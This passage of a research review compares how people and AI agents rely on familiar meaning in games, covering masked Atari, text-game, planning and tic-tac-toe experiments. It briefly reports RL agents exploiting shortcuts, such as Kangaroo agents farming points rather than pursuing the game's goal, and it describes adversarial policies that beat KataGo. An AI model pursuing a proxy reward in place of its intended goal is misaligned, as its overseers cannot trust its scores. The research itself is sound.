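The totals in the table support this order, but two of the versions changed more than one thing. The version with decoys also masked meaning, because the real objects were plain blocks, and the version without visual similarity also masked affordances. It would be fairer to compare how much time each further change added.

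| Knowledge removed | Starting point | Minutes before and after | Minutes added | Time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Meaning already masked | 4.3 to 7.7 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Visual similarity | Affordances already masked | 4.7 to 7.6 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Affordances | Original game | 1.8 to 4.7 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Meaning | Original game | 1.8 to 4.3 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Objects still come first when the effect is measured in added minutes, but similarity and affordances tie. The order nearly reverses when the increase is measured proportionally, with meaning and affordances mattering most. The experiment shows that players used all four kinds of knowledge, but it doesn't establish a firm ranking because neither measure is obviously right.

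The results also suggest that players use one kind of knowledge to make up for the loss of another. Removing each of the four kinds separately added a total of 11.7 minutes to the average time, but removing everything at once added about 18. The true increase was probably larger, because the average could not include the full times of people who gave up or would have needed more than half an hour.

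The time lost also depends on how quickly a player can relearn the missing fact. A player can learn from one fall which way gravity pulls everywhere on the screen, but in the version without visual similarity, they have to learn about each platform separately. Losing knowledge of gravity may therefore slow players less than losing knowledge of objects, even if the two are equally basic.

#### The comparison with infants

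Dubey and colleagues noticed that the order of importance of these kinds of knowledge resembles the order in which children acquire them. Infants as young as two months have a primitive notion of objects. They start to group things by similarity at three to five months. They recognise individual objects quickly and accurately only at 18 to 24 months, and can tell a walkable step from a cliff at about 18 months. The researchers suggest that the earlier a child acquires a piece of knowledge, the more it matters in play.

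The match is intriguing but weak. It involves only four items, and the results for meaning and affordances were too close to separate. Even if importance had nothing to do with age, objects would come first and similarity second by chance one time in twelve. The match also depends on using the total times. Infants have expectations about gravity early on too, but turning gravity sideways added only about a minute to players' times.

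The ages also depend on the test. *The Development of Object Function and Manipulation Knowledge* describes priming experiments, which test whether seeing one object affects a person's response to a related one. Priming based on what objects are for appeared only after the age of 10, though much younger children know what a key does. In eight-year-olds, priming based on how people handle objects disappeared once the researchers controlled for visual similarity. Knowledge of how an object looks and how to use it may not be separate enough to say which develops first.

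### Games in which the pictures mattered less

An experiment on Frostbite, a commercial Atari game, seems to contradict the finding about meaning. The player jumps across ice floes to build an igloo while avoiding some animals and collecting others. Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, in *Human Learning in Atari*, blurred the birds, fish, crabs and clams so that players could tell that something was there but not what it was. The 63 people who played the blurred game averaged 417 points in their first attempt, and the 71 who played the normal game averaged 356, but the difference was not significant.

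Before the experiment, the researchers believed that knowledge of particular things, such as birds and ice, contributes very little to how quickly people learn these games. They expected the speed to come from more general assumptions, such as that objects persist and that trying them out reveals their properties.

The experiment is less decisive than it looks. Scores varied so much that, judging from the published margins of error, blurring could have lowered scores by about 215 points, more than half the normal score, or raised them by about 340. Blurring was also a much milder change than replacing everything with blocks, because players could still easily recognise the water, the ice floes and the igloo, and so could see where to stand and where to go.

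The two games also differ in how well their pictures match their rules. The key in the platform game works like a real key. In Frostbite, birds push the player around, although real birds are too light to push a person. Tsividis and colleagues point out that a newcomer could reasonably expect a bird to be food or a threat, so recognising one is little help. Both results make sense if the value of a picture depends on how accurately it indicates the rules.

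Information about the rules did help. One group in the same study read the original instruction manual before playing and averaged 1,848 points on their first attempt. Another group watched less than a minute and a half of video of a fairly good player and averaged 1,144. Players without this help needed about five minutes to reach roughly 1,000 points. The manual is also structure that the designers provided, since the company wrote it to tell buyers what the objects do and what the goal is.

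Tsividis, Loula and colleagues later removed the pictures from 90 simple games, making every object a block of a single color, and had 300 people play them (*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, 2021). They shuffled the colors between players so that red, for example, could not always mean danger. People still typically learned a game within a few minutes and generally finished it within 1,000 actions.

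The study shows that people can learn quickly without recognizable pictures when other help remains. The blocks stood out, and blocks of the same color behaved alike, so players could use the two assumptions that Dubey and colleagues ranked highest. The study can't show how much the blocks slowed players down, because nobody played these games with normal pictures.

The researchers also wrote a program called EMPA with such assumptions built in. It assumed that the world consists of objects, that objects of one kind behave alike, and that things happen when objects touch. On 79 of the 90 games, its learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's. A conventional learning agent was over 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of the games. General assumptions are therefore enough for a program to learn games like these at roughly human speed, although EMPA had the advantage of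 receiving a list of objects and their positions instead of an image.

People may also use other assumptions. Pouncy and Gershman (2022), in *Inductive biases in theory-based reinforcement learning*, found that people have expectations about the content of a game's rules as well as their general form. When they gave a program these expectations too, it learned in a more human-like way.

### When familiar cues mislead people

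Relying on cues can also lower people's scores. Dubey and colleagues built another small game with a robot and a princess, and hid extra rewards in empty parts of the screen. The thirty people who played it assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random found the hidden rewards by chance and collected almost four times as much reward as the people did.

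The random agent got a better score than the people, even though it had no skill. The people completed the task that the picture suggested and failed only at one that nobody had told them about.

People also rely on conventions that most games share. Tsividis and colleagues noticed that once people found one way to win a game, they tended to keep using it. EMPA sometimes kept looking for other ways, because it was not built to assume that games almost always have exactly one. This habit saves people time in nearly every published game, but it would hurt them in a game with a better way to win than the first one they find.

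*Exploring Exploration* (2020) describes evidence that children explore more than adults and learn more as a result, and suggests that their lack of knowledge may make them more open. A child might therefore do better than an adult in the game with hidden rewards. But knowledge is usually an advantage. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), adults on average unlocked more of a game's achievements than children, and artificial agents needed over 100 times as many interactions as people to explore about as well.

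### People use designer structure too

People who played the original platform game followed the cues its designer had put there, yet a common objection to an agent's success is that it only did the same. Without those cues, people died about twelve times as often, and many could finish only by memorising the level, which observers would usually hold against a machine.

An agent can therefore be human-like and also use the structure that designers put into a game. An agent that slows down when the pictures disappear resembles people in that respect more than the curiosity-driven agent does, since most of the changes hardly affected the latter. The curiosity-driven agent was more robust than a person because it didn't depend on the pictures, but this isn't evidence that it understood the game more deeply.

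Two players can also use the same cue in different ways. A person who sees a key expects to find something to unlock, and fetches the key before receiving any reward in the game. A reinforcement-learning agent may learn to head for the same drawing because earlier visits to it were followed by a reward. After enough training the two would follow the same route, but they would behave differently on a first attempt. A tester could therefore count how often an agent takes the key before the door on its first attempt, with and without the pictures, and compare the result with that of human players.

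## Removing familiar meaning from tasks: experiments on AI agents

When Dubey and colleagues redrew their games, people slowed down, but an agent that had never learned what keys and ladders are was mostly unaffected. Many agents now work with text, and researchers have tested both reinforcement-learning agents and language models on text in which each word is replaced with a meaningless code.

### Text games played in code

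A text adventure such as Zork I describes a scene in words, and the player types commands. In one room, the command "move rug" uncovers a trap door. People play these games by understanding the words, so researchers used them to develop agents that understand language.

In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) tested whether a leading agent of the time needed the words. At each step, the game's software gave the agent a list of commands that would work. The agent turned the scene and each command into lists of numbers. Like the Atari agent of Mnih and colleagues, it learned from the score to estimate each command's future reward.

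In the masked version, a fixed formula assigned a random list of numbers to each piece of text. The same text always got the same numbers, but two texts that differed by one word got unrelated numbers. For example, the command "move rug" became a code such as 0x3a04, which didn't show that the command involved a rug or that it shared a word with "lift rug".

The researchers trained each version three times on each of 12 games.

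| What the agent received | Average final score, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Full text | 21% |
| Codes in place of all text | 25% |
| Only the name of the current location, with commands in words | 12% |

The agent with codes did worse in only one game, Zork I, where it averaged 35.5 points compared with 39.4 for the agent with text. Most of its overall lead came from one game, Pentari, where it nearly doubled the other agent's score, so the safest conclusion is that the two did about equally well.

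The third version shows that the agent needed the text as a set of labels for telling situations apart. Many different situations share a location name, and the agent lost almost half its score when it could not distinguish them, even though it still had the commands in words.

Labels were enough because the agent played the same game repeatedly, and most events happened the same way each time. It could learn that choosing a certain code in a certain situation tended to lead to points. The list of working commands also helped, because the agent only had to pick from it, whereas a person has to think of moving the rug. When the researchers varied the games' random events between attempts, both versions scored about 17%, though they ran this test only once per game.

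The text agent's score was therefore not evidence that it understood language. Yao and colleagues expected the codes to make the games unplayable for people, but they didn't test any human players.

### When text does help

A year later, Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games*, looked for conditions under which an agent does need text. They used six games in which the current scene often omits important information. In Zork I, for example, going down into the dark without a lantern is fatal, and the player may have seen the lantern several rooms earlier.

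The researchers gave the agent extra codes that recorded where it was and the latest description of every place it had visited. With both the text and these codes, the agent reached 36% of the maximum score, compared with 28% for text alone. When the researchers removed the text, the score fell to 21%, and in Zork I it fell from 51.2 points to 4.1.

The two studies used different codes, so this result does not necessarily contradict the earlier one. The 2021 agent had separate codes for the scene, the player's possessions and the location. Two situations with the same possessions therefore shared part of their description, and the agent could apply some of what it had learned in one to the other. Each new code covered much more at once, so a small change such as opening a window could make a situation look entirely new. On the same six games, an agent using the 2021 codes had averaged 34%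 without any text.

Text can help an agent through its meaning and through similarities in wording. "You have a lamp" and "you have a lamp and a sword" look alike even to a system that knows no English. Dubey and colleagues tested these two kinds of help separately, but removing the text removes both. Gu and colleagues suggest that text helps the agent in both ways. Their experiment gives stronger evidence for similarity, since agents did well with the 2021 codes, which kept some of the similarity but none of the meaning.

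One result in the 2021 study favors language more directly. Yao and colleagues additionally trained another version of the agent to work out which command had led from one scene to the next. They then transferred its text encoding from Zork I to a sequel, Zork III. It scored about 1 point out of 7 after 10,000 steps, while agents that learned Zork III from scratch had scored about 0.4 after 100,000. The ordinary agent's encoding transferred worse than random codes did. An agent that trains only for points in one game may keep little of the language that would help it in another.

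### Planning problems with the names removed

Removing familiar words such as "drive" and "truck" could hurt a language model's performance much more than such an agent's. Planning problems are a convenient way to test this. Each one specifies objects, a starting situation, the allowed actions and a goal, and the solver must find a series of actions that reaches the goal.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains, including stacking blocks, running an elevator and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Some involved up to 477 blocks or plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models had one attempt at each problem and could not use tools. A program checked every plan, and any valid plan counted.

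In the masked version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, relations and objects. The table shows how this would change the action of driving a truck from Paris to London. The strings in it were invented for this example.

| | Original | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Action | drive(truck1, paris, london) | f7kq(w2xm, b9rt, h4zd) |
| Must be true before | at(truck1, paris) and connected(paris, london) | n3vp(w2xm, b9rt) and j8cs(b9rt, h4zd) |
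| Stops being true | at(truck1, paris) | n3vp(w2xm, b9rt) |
| Becomes true | at(truck1, london) | n3vp(w2xm, h4zd) |

In the original, a solver can easily tell that a truck is moving and that it can't be in two cities at once. In the masked version, the solver has to work out from the rules that w2xm leaves b9rt when it reaches h4zd. Each string stands for the same thing throughout, so this mask is most like the platform game with plain colored blocks.

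| Solver | Original problems solved | Masked problems solved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | none |

Scorpion Maidu is a conventional planning program that won a section of the 2023 International Planning Competition. It searches for a plan by applying the rules and treats every name as an arbitrary label, so masking the names cannot affect it.

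All the language models in the table did worse without familiar names, but by very different amounts. GPT-4.1's successes apparently all depended on the names. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 94% as many problems with the names masked as with the original names, so most of its success did not depend on what the names mean.

Each model tried each problem only once, so a difference of a few problems is weak evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more transport problems when they were masked, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 41 masked problems about collecting spanners but only 31 of the originals. Either chance can change these totals by several problems, or familiar names sometimes make the problems harder.

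Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more reasoning for the masked problems, which the totals don't show. It sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and may have failed some problems only for that reason. Millière and Rathkopf's warning about models that get too few processing steps applies here.

### When a model recognises the masked task

A model may still recognise a problem from its structure when the names are masked. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it often identified the original domain. It recognised Sokoban, for example, from a grid where one thing pushes another. It consistently identified four of the eight domains: stacking blocks, painting floor tiles, Sokoban and transport. It never identified the other four, which involve making sandwiches, running an elevator, directing planetary rovers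 and collecting spanners.

A model that recognises a masked domain could use the knowledge that the mask was meant to remove. Once it knows that a problem is about blocks, it can use a standard method, such as putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. If the model's masked results depended on recognition, masking should have lowered its scores far more in the domains it did not recognise than in those it did.

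| Domains | Original problems solved | Masked problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Four that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised | 104 of 180 | 97 of 180 |
| Four that it did not | 141 of 180 | 134 of 180 |

It lost seven problems in each group. The model may have recognised some domains without writing this down. The unrecognised group also includes the sandwich and spanner problems, whose plans repeat the same few actions and may be easy to solve without any story. The result is still good evidence that the model could work from the rules it was reading.

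The problems were new, so the model could not have memorised their solutions. It could still have recalled a method rather than worked one out in the domains it recognised, but recall is a less likely explanation in the domains it did not. These results do not show that the model plans as a person does, because Scorpion Maidu also works from the rules alone and its search is not human-like.

Recognition can also do harm, as when a model mistakes a new game for one it already knows.

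### Following the rules of masked games

In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four models the rules of 35 games in a formal logical language. The models then received a series of five moves and had to list every fact that would be true afterward, such as the position of each chess piece. Remembering a strategy doesn't help with this task, which only requires applying the rules correctly.

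The researchers tried three masks: numbered placeholders such as "term1" and "term2", unrelated nouns such as "chair" and "forest", and random strings of five to eight characters. The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly right.

| Model | Original names | Random strings | Placeholders | Unrelated nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4 | 64.3 | 58.3 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 31.3 |
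| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Świechowski and colleagues describe the losses as mild. That is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro, particularly on a measure that gives credit for partly correct lists, where it scored 0.90 with random strings and 0.87 with the original names. But GPT-OSS 120B lost about four-fifths of its exact answers, which is too large a loss to call mild.

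They also conclude that random strings work better than placeholders, perhaps because "term17" and "term71" are easy to confuse. All four models did better with random strings on the lenient measure, but only two did on exact answers. The other two did slightly better with placeholders.

Every model gave the fewest exact answers with unrelated nouns. Similarly, in the platform game, misleading pictures slowed people down more than plain blocks did.

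Even the original names could mislead the models. The written rules of a trading game called "farmers" did not say that a player who buys one kind of goods loses any other kind they were holding, though common sense would suggest it. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the rules contained mistakes, it pointed out the omission. But when the two Gemini models had to apply the rules as written, they answered as if the missing rule were there. Such mistakes lower the score on the original version, so the score may drop only slightly after masking even if masking takes away a lot of useful knowledge, because it also takes away some knowledge that misled the models.

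The effect of placeholders also depends on the length of the task. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they lowered the share of exact answers by 8.9 percentage points after one move and by 18.1 points after ten. A short test can therefore understate how much a model would depend on familiar names in a long game.

### Tic-tac-toe in disguise

Replacing names leaves the form of a game intact. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, went further and rewrote tic-tac-toe as games that look quite different. In one version, players take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This is tic-tac-toe because the numbers fit into a grid in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

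```
2  7  6
9  5  1
4  3  8
```

Another version adds 5 to every number, which raises the target to 30. A third is a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps. The mildest disguise keeps the grid but omits the game's name and replaces X and O with B and W.

Nine models each played 100 games of every version against an opponent that never makes a mistake. The researchers counted how often each model chose one of the best available moves, ignoring positions where every move was equally good. The table gives the percentages for five of the models.

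| Model | Normal game | Numbers adding to 15 | Numbers adding to 30 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 70.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 100 | 98.6 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 88.8 | 78.5 | 84.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro played every disguised version of tic-tac-toe perfectly, but it named the game in 83% to 99% of its reasoning summaries, depending on the version. It could have translated each version back into tic-tac-toe and played from memory.

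The results for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite are more informative. In the version that adds up to 30, it named tic-tac-toe in only 26% of its summaries but still chose a best move 99.1% of the time. In the river story, it named the game in a similar 19% of summaries but played much worse. Failing to recognise the game therefore can't be the main reason for its trouble with the story. The story may have been harder to turn into a sum.

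These disguises change what the player has to do as well as what the task means. The normal game involves looking for lines on a grid, while the number game requires addition. Several models played better when the numbers had to add up to 15 than in the normal game. Rada and Lisý suggest that this well-known puzzle was probably in the models' training data, but adding three numbers may also be easier for a language model than reading a grid written as text.

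The disguises made no apparent difference to GPT-5.4's accuracy, but it wrote more than four times as many tokens per move in the river story (an average of 3,588) as in the normal game (807).

Playing well in every disguised version of a game also does not guarantee playing well elsewhere. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each lost all ten games of ordinary Connect Four against a search program of moderate strength.

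### Masks that hide too little or too much

Researchers who try to hide a task's familiar meaning can easily hide less than they intend, or hide something else along with it. *TextAtari* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) turns 23 Atari games into written descriptions for language models. Its "obscured" condition replaces nouns such as "ghost" and "ball" with "item". The instructions still describe the game and its goal, so a model could infer much of what the items are. Giving different objects the same name also makes them harder to tell apart, which could hurt a player who had never relied on what the names mean.

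The models were also too weak for the test to reveal much. Li and colleagues used three small models, which scored below 10% of human level in more than 90% of the scenarios. A model that scores near zero can't lose much when the words are removed, whatever it relies on. GPT-3.5 was also too weak in the planning experiment, where it solved none of the original or masked problems. Adding information gave a clearer result in *TextAtari*, where game manuals and recordings of skilled play more than doubled the models' performance on average.

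The form of the replacement names can also matter. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) introduces a game in which an agent has to open a set of locked doors within a limited number of actions. The agent can search the doors for keys, or find the right two fragments and combine them into a machine that supplies keys. To stop models from guessing the recipe from familiar games, the researchers gave the objects new random names in every attempt.

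Claude Opus played the same puzzle 40 times with each of three kinds of meaningless name: invented words such as "mifkand", random strings such as "5GOSZE6r", and single letters. It did best with single letters, opening all the doors in 26 attempts and making no errors tracking the objects. Since only the names changed and none of them meant anything, their form probably made the difference. Anyone who had tested only invented words or only random strings would have underestimated the model, and might have blamed its weaker results on the loss of meaning.

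Invented words can still carry meaning if they contain pieces of real ones. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues therefore rejected any invented word that began or ended with a real four-letter word.

Agents did better with single letters than with random strings in this game, and often did better with random strings than with numbered placeholders in the study of 35 games. These results are compatible because letters are short and distinct, random strings are long but distinct, and numbered placeholders look alike. But letters would soon run out in a game with many objects.

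Even with single letters masking which objects mattered, the model still received the goal and the possible actions in plain English. According to the opening message, it was in a sealed vault, had to open all the locked doors, and could examine, combine, use or pick up objects.

### What a change in the score can show

A drop in score after masking is evidence that an agent was using human meaning, as long as the mask did not make the task harder in some other way. A solver that ignores names can help check this. The planner Scorpion Maidu solved exactly as many masked problems as original ones, so the problems themselves were no harder. But this check can't detect difficulties that only a language model has, such as confusing similar strings or running out of tokens. Researchers can check for those by trying several kinds of name. If letters, strings and placeholders all lower the score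 by the same amount, the form of the names is unlikely to be the cause.

A score that stays the same is harder to interpret. Neither the planner Scorpion Maidu nor the text-game agent needed meaningful words, but the planner worked out the consequences of the rules, while the agent learned from repeated play which codes led to points. On an unfamiliar problem, the planner could start searching at once, but the agent would face new codes that resembled nothing it had learned.

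A masked task is therefore most informative when it is also new. The agent then can't rely on having practised it, though it may still recognise the type of problem and recall a method. So Gemini 3.1 Pro's results in the four unrecognised domains are better evidence of abstract reasoning than the text-game agent's scores, which did not fall.

These experiments can't show whether such reasoning is human-like, because none of them tested people on the masked tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer planning problems without familiar names. If people's performance dropped far more than that, it would suggest that the model solves the problems differently from them.

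## Changing a game after training

A drop in an agent's score after masking may only mean that the game became harder for any player. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by training an agent on the normal game, stopping its training, and then testing it on a version that is easier, or at least no harder, for people. If its score collapses, the reason can't be that the game became harder in a way that would also affect people. The agent must have relied on some feature of the original game that people don't need.

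Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, applied this test to many Atari games. Their clearest case is Pong, where a team with some of the same members had already found that agents weren't playing the way their scores suggested.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong is a simple form of table tennis. Each player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen to return a ball, and the first to score 21 points wins. The agent plays against a computer-controlled paddle. Researchers report the agent's points minus the opponent's, so results range from −21 to 21.

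*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can win at Pong while largely ignoring the ball, which people watch when they play. The paper describes agents built so that a person can read their decisions. These agents receive a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. They calculate relations such as the distance between two objects, then choose an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on those numbers. In Pong, the tree compared the height of the agent's paddle with the height of the opponent's paddle.

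This works because the game's designers, who needed a competent opponent for human players, programmed the opponent's paddle to follow the ball up and down with a slight delay. The researchers recorded the heights of that paddle and the ball every ten frames during 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match. An agent that stays level with the opponent's paddle is therefore nearly always level with the ball. The paddle may even be a more reliable guide than the ball itself, because the ball flickers on the screen.

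In a changed version called LazyEnemy, the opponent stops moving once it has returned the ball. Suppose it hits the ball at a height of 60 and the ball reaches the agent's side at a height of 140. In the normal game, the opponent's paddle follows the ball to about 140, so an agent that copies it ends up in the right place. In LazyEnemy, the opponent stays at 60, and the agent copies it and stays there too. Paddles are 16 units tall, so the ball misses the agent's paddle by a wide margin. A player who watches the ball would reach 140 in both versions, and would find the motionless opponent easier to beat.

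Agents that had learned the normal game could no longer return the ball reliably. They also fell to the level of random play when the opponent was invisible but otherwise played as usual. This second test is less clean because a person who aims shots away from the opponent would also lose useful information.

For the agents with decision trees, anyone can read the shortcut in the tree. The evidence is less direct for conventional agents, which learn from the screen image. They might have failed because they had never seen a ball in flight beside a motionless opponent. Either way, their play depended on the opponent's paddle in a way that isn't needed to return a ball.

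#### Why the attention maps misled

An importance map marks the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choice of action. For conventional Pong agents, these maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a player trying to hit the ball past an opponent.

But such a map shows only that an object affects the agent's choice, not how. It would highlight the opponent's paddle whether the agent was aiming away from it or copying its height. Only changing the paddle's behavior could distinguish the two. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore combines measurements of attention with tests on altered games, which it repeats after every million steps of training.

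#### Removing the shortcut

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents. These averaged 17.5 points in the normal game, compared with 17.2 for agents that could use the opponent's position. They could also play when the opponent was invisible. The shortcut therefore gave no real advantage, and no one could have detected it from scores in the normal game.

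An agent can also score well in Pong with a poor model of how the ball moves. Some agents learn a model that predicts the next screen and practise inside it. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) reproduced five such agents, froze their models and trained new players entirely inside them. One agent, STORM, had averaged 18.7 points, but the player trained inside its frozen model lost every real game 21–0. The models sometimes predicted that the ball would vanish or reverse direction for no reason. The original agents may have played well despite these errors partly because they kept correcting their models with new experience, although freezing the models earlier in training did not harm every agent. The researchers trained only one copy of each original agent.

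### Easier versions of many games

The software for these tests, *HackAtari* (2024), began with 50 variations of 16 Atari games. By the time of the 2025 study it had over 224 variations of 33 games. It changes values in a game's memory while the game runs. Some variations change only colors, and others change how the game plays. Besides the lazy opponent in Pong, they include:

- **Freeway.** The player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. In one variation the cars stand still, so the player no longer has to time the crossing.
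- **Kangaroo.** A mother kangaroo climbs to the top floor to free her joey from some monkeys, while other monkeys get in her way. One variation stops the monkeys from appearing.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues tested agents trained on 200 million frames of a normal game, about as much play as Mnih and colleagues gave their agent. They also studied human players on 15 of the games. According to the paper's appendix, 160 people completed the study and the researchers analysed the results of 128, although the main text gives 134.

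People improved on most of the 15 games, but the agents tended to get much worse. The most robust agent that learned from the screen used IMPALA, a training method that collects experience from many copies of a game at once. Even this agent lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

Freeway is an especially clear example, because a road with no moving traffic is easier for the player in every respect. The agent may have learned to step forward when the cars form certain patterns, and then waited for patterns that never appeared. The score alone can't confirm this, but it does show that the agent had not learned to walk whenever the way is clear.

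The Kangaroo result is harder to interpret. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues had found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, because this earns more points than climbing. Such an agent has learned to pursue a different goal from the one in the game's documentation. Removing the monkeys takes away the points it was collecting, so its score would fall even if the change did not confuse it.

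### Agents that receive objects instead of images

The agents might have failed because of poor perception. A network trained on pixels has to learn that a patch of color is a car, and it may no longer recognize the car when the color changes. To check this, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues also tested *object-centred agents*, which receive a description of the objects on the screen instead of the image.

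Changing colors had no effect on these agents because their input did not include color. But most changes to how the games play still hurt their performance, so poor vision can explain some of the failures but not most of them. An agent can have the positions of the objects without learning which ones matter. The Pong agents with decision trees, for example, received the ball's exact position but still used the opponent's paddle.

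This also limits what an object-based description of an agent can show about human-like cognition. People divide a scene into objects, and in a sense an object-centred agent does too, but people also expect the objects to behave in certain ways. For example, they know that a ball keeps moving when the opponent stands still.

### A second set of games with the same result

Altering a game's memory could have side effects, which might cause some of the failures. For *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch, which let them change the rules directly. They could also make changes that had been impossible before, such as moving Kangaroo's ladders, whose positions the original game does not store in memory.

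Agents trained on 15 of the rewritten games with PPO, a widely used learning method, usually scored lower on changed versions, including when the change made the game simpler. On several games, agents that learned from the screen failed when only the pictures changed and the play stayed the same. The agents also learned the same shortcuts in the rewritten games as in the originals, for example in Kangaroo. Side effects of altering the memory are therefore unlikely to explain the general pattern.

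This experiment used only one learning method and trained each agent for just 10 million steps. Longer training might have helped, but the agents in the 2025 study had trained for much longer and failed in similar ways.

*JAXtari* also reports that an agent can't simply move from an original Atari game to a rewritten one. Small differences in timing or in the random numbers are enough to disrupt it, even though people who compared the two versions side by side found that they played alike. So a collapse after a change does not always mean the agent learned a shortcut like the one in Pong. The agent may instead have fitted its behavior so closely to many details of one program that almost any difference disrupts it. Researchers need further evidence, such as a readable decision tree, to tell these explanations apart.

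### Objections to the comparison with people

People also did worse on one changed game, Ms. Pac-Man, so an agent's failure there is weak evidence that it learned a shortcut. *JAXtari* notes more generally that some changes alter a game's goal, its difficulty or the best way to play it. It recommends reporting these separately from changes that affect only appearance and from real simplifications.

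The agents were also at a disadvantage when the game changed. The human players appear to have learned from their instructions what was different, but the agents could not receive such instructions. People could also keep learning as they played the new version, while the agents received no retraining. The results therefore show what the agents had learned from the original game, not what their learning methods could achieve with practice on the new one.

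Retraining may not take long. *JAXtari* reports that 100 million steps of training from images can run in under an hour, and that agents can sometimes adapt to a change in minutes. But at that speed a minute of training covers over 1.6 million steps, or more than seven hours of play, while a person who sees that the cars have stopped can cross the road on the first attempt.

A different defence is that IMPALA stayed above the human benchmark on average, even in the changed games. Researchers usually compare Atari scores on a scale where random play is 0 and the human benchmark is 100:

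normalised score = 100 × (agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

An agent that starts far enough above people can lose much of its performance on this scale and still be ahead of them. In the game Boxing, for example, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues list scores of 99.5 for an agent, 4.3 for people and 0.1 for random play, which gives the agent a normalised score of about 2,367. If the agent lost half its points, it would still score more than ten times the human benchmark.

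IMPALA's average is therefore good evidence that it keeps considerable ability after the changes. But the average doesn't explain why its scores fell on games that were made easier. A player who understood the original game as people do would have had no reason to get worse.

The same group has also looked for ways to prevent these failures. *JAXtari* suggests varying a game's rules and pictures during training so that no single detail becomes a reliable shortcut. It also points to *Kintsugi*, a 2026 method that repairs an agent by editing a readable store of its knowledge. Testing is still necessary with either approach, because an agent that has practised with moving and stationary opponents may pass the LazyEnemy test and still depend on something that nobody thought to vary.

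### Superhuman Go programs and weak opponents

A similar failure occurs in the board game Go without any change to the rules. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, a leading Go program, is far stronger than any human player.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that these programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, even though amateur players can easily beat them.

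The best-known attack leads KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring, and KataGo fails to rescue it in time. As with the lazy opponent in Pong, the attacker should not be too difficult for a superhuman player, since amateurs can beat it. KataGo loses because the attacker creates positions that KataGo misjudges.

Letting KataGo search longer does not solve the problem, since the attack could succeed even when the program made 10 million visits to possible positions before each move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, also learned to carry out the attack without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs, so the weakness is not limited to KataGo.

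KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes new ring attacks that still won 65% of games against a version from December 2023. After further training, a version from May 2024 lost 56% of games to an attack that used a larger ring. The researchers note that people find all these shapes easy to handle. The extra training made KataGo harder to beat but evidently did not teach it to judge rings in general.

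The comparison with people is not entirely equal, because the attackers learned by playing KataGo repeatedly and keeping whatever worked, and nobody can search for a human player's weaknesses so thoroughly. Such a search might find strange human mistakes too. But ordinary players can handle the ring positions, so this particular mistake does distinguish KataGo's play from theirs. KataGo is still superior in normal games, which shows that a program can be very strong against its usual opponents and still make a mistake that a beginner's understanding of capture would prevent.

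### Whether the results extend to language-model agents

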